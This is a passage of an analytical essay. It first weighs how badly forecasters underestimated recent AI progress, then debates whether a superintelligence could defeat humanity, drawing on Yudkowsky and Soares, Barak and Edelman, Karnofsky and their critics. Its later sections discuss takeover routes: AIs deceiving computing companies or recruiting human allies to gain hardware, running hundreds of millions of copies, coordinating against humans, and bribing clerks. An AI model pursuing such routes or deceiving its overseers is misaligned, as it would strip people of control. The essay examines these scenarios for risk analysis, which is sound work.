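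Some forecasts were low more because of the questions' rules than because of the mathematics. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The question required the Clay Institute to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% will probably score very well even though AI solved a problem in time. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. People could also dispute what was solved. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof settles the problem as written, but that some mathematicians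 may call its method a loophole.

### One miss and a run of misses

A 5% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. If someone gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events and is perfectly calibrated, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. People will remember that one and forget the other nineteen. *AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025*, a Metaculus question by the users clearthis and Caracoa, had an earlier deadline. The median forecast was 1%, and no AI solved a problem in time. The 5% forecast does count against the forecasters compared with anyone who had said 50% beforehand, since the outcome shifts the odds between them tenfold, but this is evidence from only one question.

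*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had himself argued for fast progress.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
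| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. The mathematician Daniel Litt had bet that AI would not write a paper good enough for a top journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* describes how he conceded in August 2026.

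If a forecaster's median is unbiased, the result is as likely to fall above it as below it. Five independent medians would all be too low one time in 32. But the five in the table aren't independent, because one improvement in training can raise a maths score, a programming score and a company's revenue together. If all five always moved together, five misses would be no more surprising than one. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and not all of them missed. He and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

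Misses in successive years are stronger evidence of bias. A forecaster who was too low last year can see the error and raise her next forecast, so if she learns properly, her last miss should not predict the direction of her next one. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests, so the pattern began before the forecasts in Todd's tally. That looks like a consistent bias rather than bad luck, though a single surprise can throw off forecasts for several years if they were all made at the same time.

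Not all forecasts showed this bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined another set, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, though, the median was 20 percentage points too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%.

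Todd says superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. This doesn't prove that the leaders are better forecasters in general. They have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, and anyone who always predicts it will look skilled whenever it happens. We could only test whether they would predict a slowdown if one occurred.

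Todd attributes his errors partly to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 8% after two more years, while doubling every year gives 16%. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, and his forecasts often landed halfway between. Popper had warned about this problem when he distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change. Eclipses are predictable centuries ahead because the solar system, unlike AI research, is isolated and repeats itself.

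Forecasters have begun to adjust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters gave AI a higher probability of becoming one of the most important technologies in history than they had nine months earlier. If they have adjusted enough, some of their next errors should be overestimates.

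## Would a better predictor outcompete humans?

Forecasters may have learned to expect faster progress in AI. Whether a system that predicts and steers far better than we do could also defeat us is a separate question. In simplified form, the rationalists' argument that it could is:

1. A mind that predicts and steers better has more control over what happens.
2. There is a lot of headroom above humans, so much better predicting and steering is possible.
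3. This advantage holds in the domains that decide a conflict, such as technology, strategy, persuasion and war.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours would win.

*AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory page on AI risk, supports the argument with an analogy to chimpanzees. If all the world's chimpanzees banded together against us, we would win, even though they are physically stronger and even if they were as numerous as we are.

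The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises leave out the advantages each side starts with. By Alexander's figures, a chess program can give a top player a handicap of about 2.4 pawns and still win. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so a program that started without one would probably lose, even though it would still be the much better player. Humans would enter a conflict with most of the factories, armies and legal authority, and they could switch computers off. The rationalists therefore need to add that either the advantage in skill is large enough to overcome this head start, or AI systems will have acquired much of the world's resources before any conflict begins.

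### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

An obvious objection is that Yudkowsky can't know that a mind much smarter than ours will win if, on his own view, nobody can predict what it will do. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, he and Soares answer that it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win, even though its moves are hard to predict. Anyone who could reliably guess its moves would be at least as good at chess as Stockfish.

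In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he is too weak a chess player to tell the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from those of an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, where he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

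His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a strange city. At each junction he can't predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Twenty such junctions allow about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns, but he is confident of arriving at the airport. He can predict this without knowing where the drive begins, but he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

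Pinball, like Kasparov's chess game, has unpredictable steps and a predictable end, since the ball always reaches the bottom. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that someone who knew the odds for every bounce could work out where the ball would end up, but that to predict the result of Kasparov's game we need to know that he is trying to win.

We would not know a superintelligence's goal. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know where her excellent driver is going can't say where she will end up. She can still predict that she won't reach the airport if the driver wants to go elsewhere and she can't take the wheel. The rationalists likewise predict that humans won't get what they want, which requires only that the machine's goals conflict with ours and that it can prevail.

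It is harder to establish that a better predictor would beat humans outside chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games. Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one. That confidence comes from a long record of machines beating people at chess, and no such record exists for conflicts between a superintelligence and humanity.

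AlphaZero could also teach itself because the rules of chess fit into a short program and a player can start again after any mistake. The real world lacks both advantages. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review on the website Understanding AI, finds a tension between two of the book's claims. The early chapters argue that AI models are too complex for humans to make them reliably follow instructions. The book later describes trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood" and concludes that any intelligence that understands biochemistry deeply enough could build self-replicating factories for its own purposes. If complexity keeps humans from controlling AI models, it should also make a superintelligence's engineering projects harder than the book suggests.

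Chess has fixed boundaries too. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Stockfish wins whatever its opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off", but in a real conflict no rule stops an opponent from turning the machine off.

Chess also has no element of chance. Suppose a coin toss decided 80% of games and skill decided the rest. A perfect player would then win only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of games, but would come out ahead in a match of 101 games about 98% of the time. The weaker side is therefore much more likely to win a single contest than a long series. Competition between companies is more like the match, while an attempted coup is more like a single game, because a failed plotter may not get a second try.

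### An AI adviser or an AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) dispute the third premise. They expect AI to surpass humans at many kinds of work, including software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but doubt that it would have a comparable advantage at running companies and countries.

They classify work by whether its goals are short-term or long-term. A programmer or an engineer has short-term goals, because other people can judge a program or a bridge design on its own merits. The head of a company or country has long-term goals, because nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until the organisation has carried it out. By this standard, choosing shares to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, and maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one.

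Barak and Edelman expect greater intelligence to help less the further ahead one plans. They compare plans involving many people over many years to weather forecasts, in which a sophisticated model loses its advantage over a simple one when the forecast extends far enough ahead. Beyond some point, the best available method is a rule of thumb, which a moderately skilled planner can apply as well as a brilliant one.

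Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a firm to use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its advice in terms of something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to increase the firm's market share. The human managers decide, and later check whether the share has grown. An AI chief executive picks a strategy for the coming years that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every reply. The firm benefits only if it trusts the AI blindly and follows the strategy to the end. They see almost no evidence that such elaborate strategies pay off in an unpredictable world, and they doubt a sensible board would accept one.

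So they don't expect a firm run entirely by AI to have a decisive advantage over one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. In their view, humans would lose control only if somebody built powerful AIs with long-term goals and these were so much more useful in several important domains than any AI with only short-term goals that people using the second kind could not keep up.

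### What the Swedish scores show

Barak and Edelman's evidence about humans comes from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The average score on these tests is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings in kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
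| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The leaders earn more than the professionals but score lower. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

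The army's scale could not have shown that, because it stops at 9, which is only two standard deviations above average. The heads of large firms still score well below 9, so part of the point holds. But the table also contains evidence against their theory, because the average score among heads of firms rises with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. Larger firms presumably need plans that cover more people and more time, and under their theory intelligence should matter less for such plans. The doctors' lead may also partly reflect how people enter the profession, since medical schools choose students largely by their academic results, and voters and company boards don't choose leaders that way.

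AI Impacts makes two further criticisms. First, finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them can be difficult. In a chaotic system, each addition to intelligence improves performance less than the last, but the best possible performance may still require a lot of intelligence. Second, leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and people who have more of one quality may have less of another.

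Even without such a trade-off, a need for several qualities could explain the scores. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on nine unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence. Someone whose total is three standard deviations above average will typically be only 3/√9 = 1 standard deviation above average on each trait, which is close to the 0.85 in the table. Yet if the same person became three standard deviations more intelligent and nothing else changed, the total would rise by one standard deviation.

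AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero. It thinks humans with narrow AI tools probably could not compete, because humans are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay added that an AI would need to find only one elaborate plan that worked.

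### When agents finish a day's work

In 2022 reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Barak and Edelman argued that it might struggle with long tasks because a system rewarded only at the end would almost never get a reward to learn from. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts survive ten steps but only 0.6% survive a hundred. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this obstacle was less serious than it looked. Agents can test partial work and back out of many dead ends.

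The distinction depends on how easily people can judge the result, so these successes don't contradict it. Mathematicians could check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and a program that takes a month to write can still pass its tests on the day it is finished. By this standard, AI has advanced most where Barak and Edelman expected. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Chollet as saying that AI still cannot do any job from 2022 "end-to-end", although it does many of the tasks within those jobs.

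However, some scientific work doesn't fit either category. Another commenter on the essay cited Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The plan's value was not obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Meanwhile, many company heads concentrate on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election.

The new agents are stronger evidence against Barak and Edelman's claim that training on short-term objectives is unlikely to produce long-term goals. Their example is a model that writes "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions are very surprising, but after ten or so the next "blah" is easy to predict. Suppose that ordinary text has a log loss of 2 bits per word, while each of the first ten "blahs" has a loss of 15 bits and each later one has a loss of 0.1. Over 100 words, the total loss is 200 bits for ordinary text and 159 for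 "blah". A model that minimized the total would write "blah" despite the high early losses. GPT-3 didn't, because its developers had trained it to predict each token of human text, without regard to later ones.

When developers reward an agent for the result of a day-long task, they encourage it to accept early losses for later gains. The plans it learns this way still cover hours or days, while Barak and Edelman were writing about plans that cover years. Training on longer tasks would narrow that gap, but a year-long strategy takes a year to test unless someone can simulate the world well enough to test it faster.

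### An advantage over rivals

The best reply to arguments from unpredictability is that winning takes only a sufficient advantage over the other side, not perfect foresight. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* summarises this as "dominant doesn't mean perfect". Stockfish beats every human player even though it misjudges some known positions. In some composed puzzles, a person can see that every move forces the next for a couple of hundred moves, while the program fails to find that sequence among the alternatives.

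*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that prediction has real limits but that humans need not be close to them. It differs here from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, quoting his view that limited foresight fundamentally limits intelligent decisions. It cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who described poker and warfare as highly uncertain activities in which the best moves still reliably improve the chance of success. A good poker player doesn't know the next card but still wins money from weaker players over thousands of hands. Even in politics, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other forecasters predicted them 100 days ahead.

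An AI could also outcompete people without understanding the world more deeply than they do. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes a system that can do only what a human can do working remotely on a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained it could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. The numbers depend on Cotra's assumptions, but the argument holds as long as the population of capable workers is very large.

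Barak and Edelman's account of history supports Karnofsky's case. They write that Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and could build on more people's work. In their view, individual intelligence has not been the limit on humanity's achievements since language developed. If so, a large population of AIs that shared everything each one learned could be formidable even if no single AI were a genius. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect one AI to outthink everybody.

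An AI that thought and acted a hundred times faster than its opponents would need less foresight, because it could correct its plans far more often. A new weapon could also shift the balance of power, even if its owner could not predict the enemy's next move.

A plan can also allow for failures. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could secure computers of their own by recruiting human allies to rent them, or by deceiving the companies that run them. Suppose an AI makes twenty such attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the AI doesn't have to predict which one will. This assumes the attempts are independent. If the first failure alerted everybody, the other nineteen might have no chance of success.

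### Humans will have AI too

Future humans would have AI to help them compete with such a system. Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between AIs with long-term goals and people assisted by AIs with short-term goals. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people using it.

This is worth taking seriously partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it. An AI could find a solution that no human would have found and then explain it well enough for humans to use. Barak and Edelman also hope that AI tools will help people prove mathematically that important software is secure, which would protect it against both hostile AIs and human hackers.

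Narayanan and Kapoor mention a less encouraging precedent, chess, in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program could consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also uses the history of chess to suggest how well their argument may hold up over time. A player who can't see why the program's move is best can only accept it or play a worse one.

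Running a company differs from playing chess if the best decisions have explanations that people can check. If they don't, a firm that insists on explanations will lose some of the benefit of using AI, and competition may push it to give the AI more authority. Even a firm whose AI explains its decisions well could fall behind if its managers need a day to approve what a rival's AI decides in a minute.

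Karnofsky argues that AIs belonging to different companies and governments won't keep each other in check if they share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to coordinate against us. The outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans. But he assumes this coordination for the sake of argument. If many of the AIs sided with their users instead, the hundreds of millions of copies would be split between the two sides.

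Existing institutions might also restrain a superintelligence. Reason observes that markets predict shortages and steer resources without any individual in control, so they too fit Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence. An AI would have to deal with markets, governments and millions of people reacting to its actions. Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that make people cooperate. Kapoor similarly holds, according to a Carnegie Endowment podcast summary, that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield power.

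These points are reasons to doubt that an AI could seize power from outside. But in Karnofsky's main scenario, people hand over much of the power themselves. Companies give AIs a part in important decisions, and perhaps control of vehicles, robots and weapons, because it is profitable. By the time of any conflict, humans could have lost much of their initial advantage.

### Is the conclusion hidden in the definition?

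Some critics object to how the argument defines intelligence. According to *Reason*, Yudkowsky and Soares build steering into the meaning of the word, so that any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. But an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without clearing the traffic. In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson compared a general theory of intelligence to a general theory of "betterness", and doubted that either would add much power. *AI can win a conflict against us* is especially vulnerable to this objection because it counts "any traits that go into making effective decisions" as intelligence.

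A definition that refers to success can still be informative. *The Futility of Intelligence* compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast tells us that it didn't win because of a head start or because its competitors weren't trying. We can also time the cheetah on Monday and use the result to forecast Tuesday's race. Chess ratings similarly use results against some opponents to predict results against others. Claims about intelligence would be circular only if our sole evidence that a system was intelligent were its victory in the conflict we were trying to predict.

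The argument does fail if "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Will AI far exceed humans at it? | Would such an AI win a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at mathematics, programming and similar tasks | It already does at some of them | Uncertain |
| Skill at achieving one's goals in the world, even against opposition | Uncertain | Very probably, almost by definition |

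Confidence that humans would lose depends on the second meaning, but progress in mathematics is evidence only about the first. The rationalists therefore have to show that systems trained on the tasks in the first row will acquire the abilities in the second. Patel thinks this connection is weak because developers are making AI smarter by training it on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding.

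Developers now train language models to carry out long tasks, so the skills in the first row already include some planning and acting. Reason's review therefore overstates the gap when it describes the models as pure predictors and claims that the parts of an agent that plan and act are conventional, hand-built software. The models can't yet win a war or govern a country, and nobody knows how much they would improve at either with more training of this kind.

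### Proofs, codes and wars

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and cryptography, where there is little irreducible uncertainty. Finding two smaller numbers that multiply to 8,051 may take several attempts, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Some codes are secure only because nobody can quickly find such factors for numbers with hundreds of digits. A better calculator would need no new observations to find them, or to work out a distant digit of pi.

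An AI can also practise on millions of such problems and find out at once whether it was right. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Experts perform well in fields such as mathematics, chess and weather forecasting, and badly in fields such as intelligence analysis and stockbroking. Those who perform well usually face similar tasks repeatedly and get clear feedback. An intelligence analyst meets a different situation each time and may never learn whether a judgment was correct. A machine trained to do the analyst's job would have the same problem.

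Politics over long periods may be even harder to predict. Kahneman and Klein asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They wrote that it would surely have been very different, but that nobody can know how. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will probably remain bad at predicting rare, surprising events such as political revolutions.

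But an advantage in a predictable domain can help in an unpredictable one. A general who reads the enemy's messages knows more about tomorrow's attack without having a better theory of war. Some messages can't be decoded by any amount of intelligence. If the enemy encrypts a six-letter order with a random six-letter key and never uses the key again, the coded text is equally compatible with ATTACK and DEFEND, so a superintelligence that had only the text could not tell which was meant. It might still get the key by bribing a clerk. Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would help much with persuasion, since people struggle to talk a dog out of a bone. But bribery could work even if most clerks refused, because the superintelligence could try many of them and would need only one to agree.

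The physicists who designed the atomic bomb gave the United States an enormously powerful weapon without having to forecast the course of the war. The government decided where to use it, which fits Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world. An AI that invented a comparable weapon wouldn't decide how it was used either, as long as humans controlled the factories and the armed forces.
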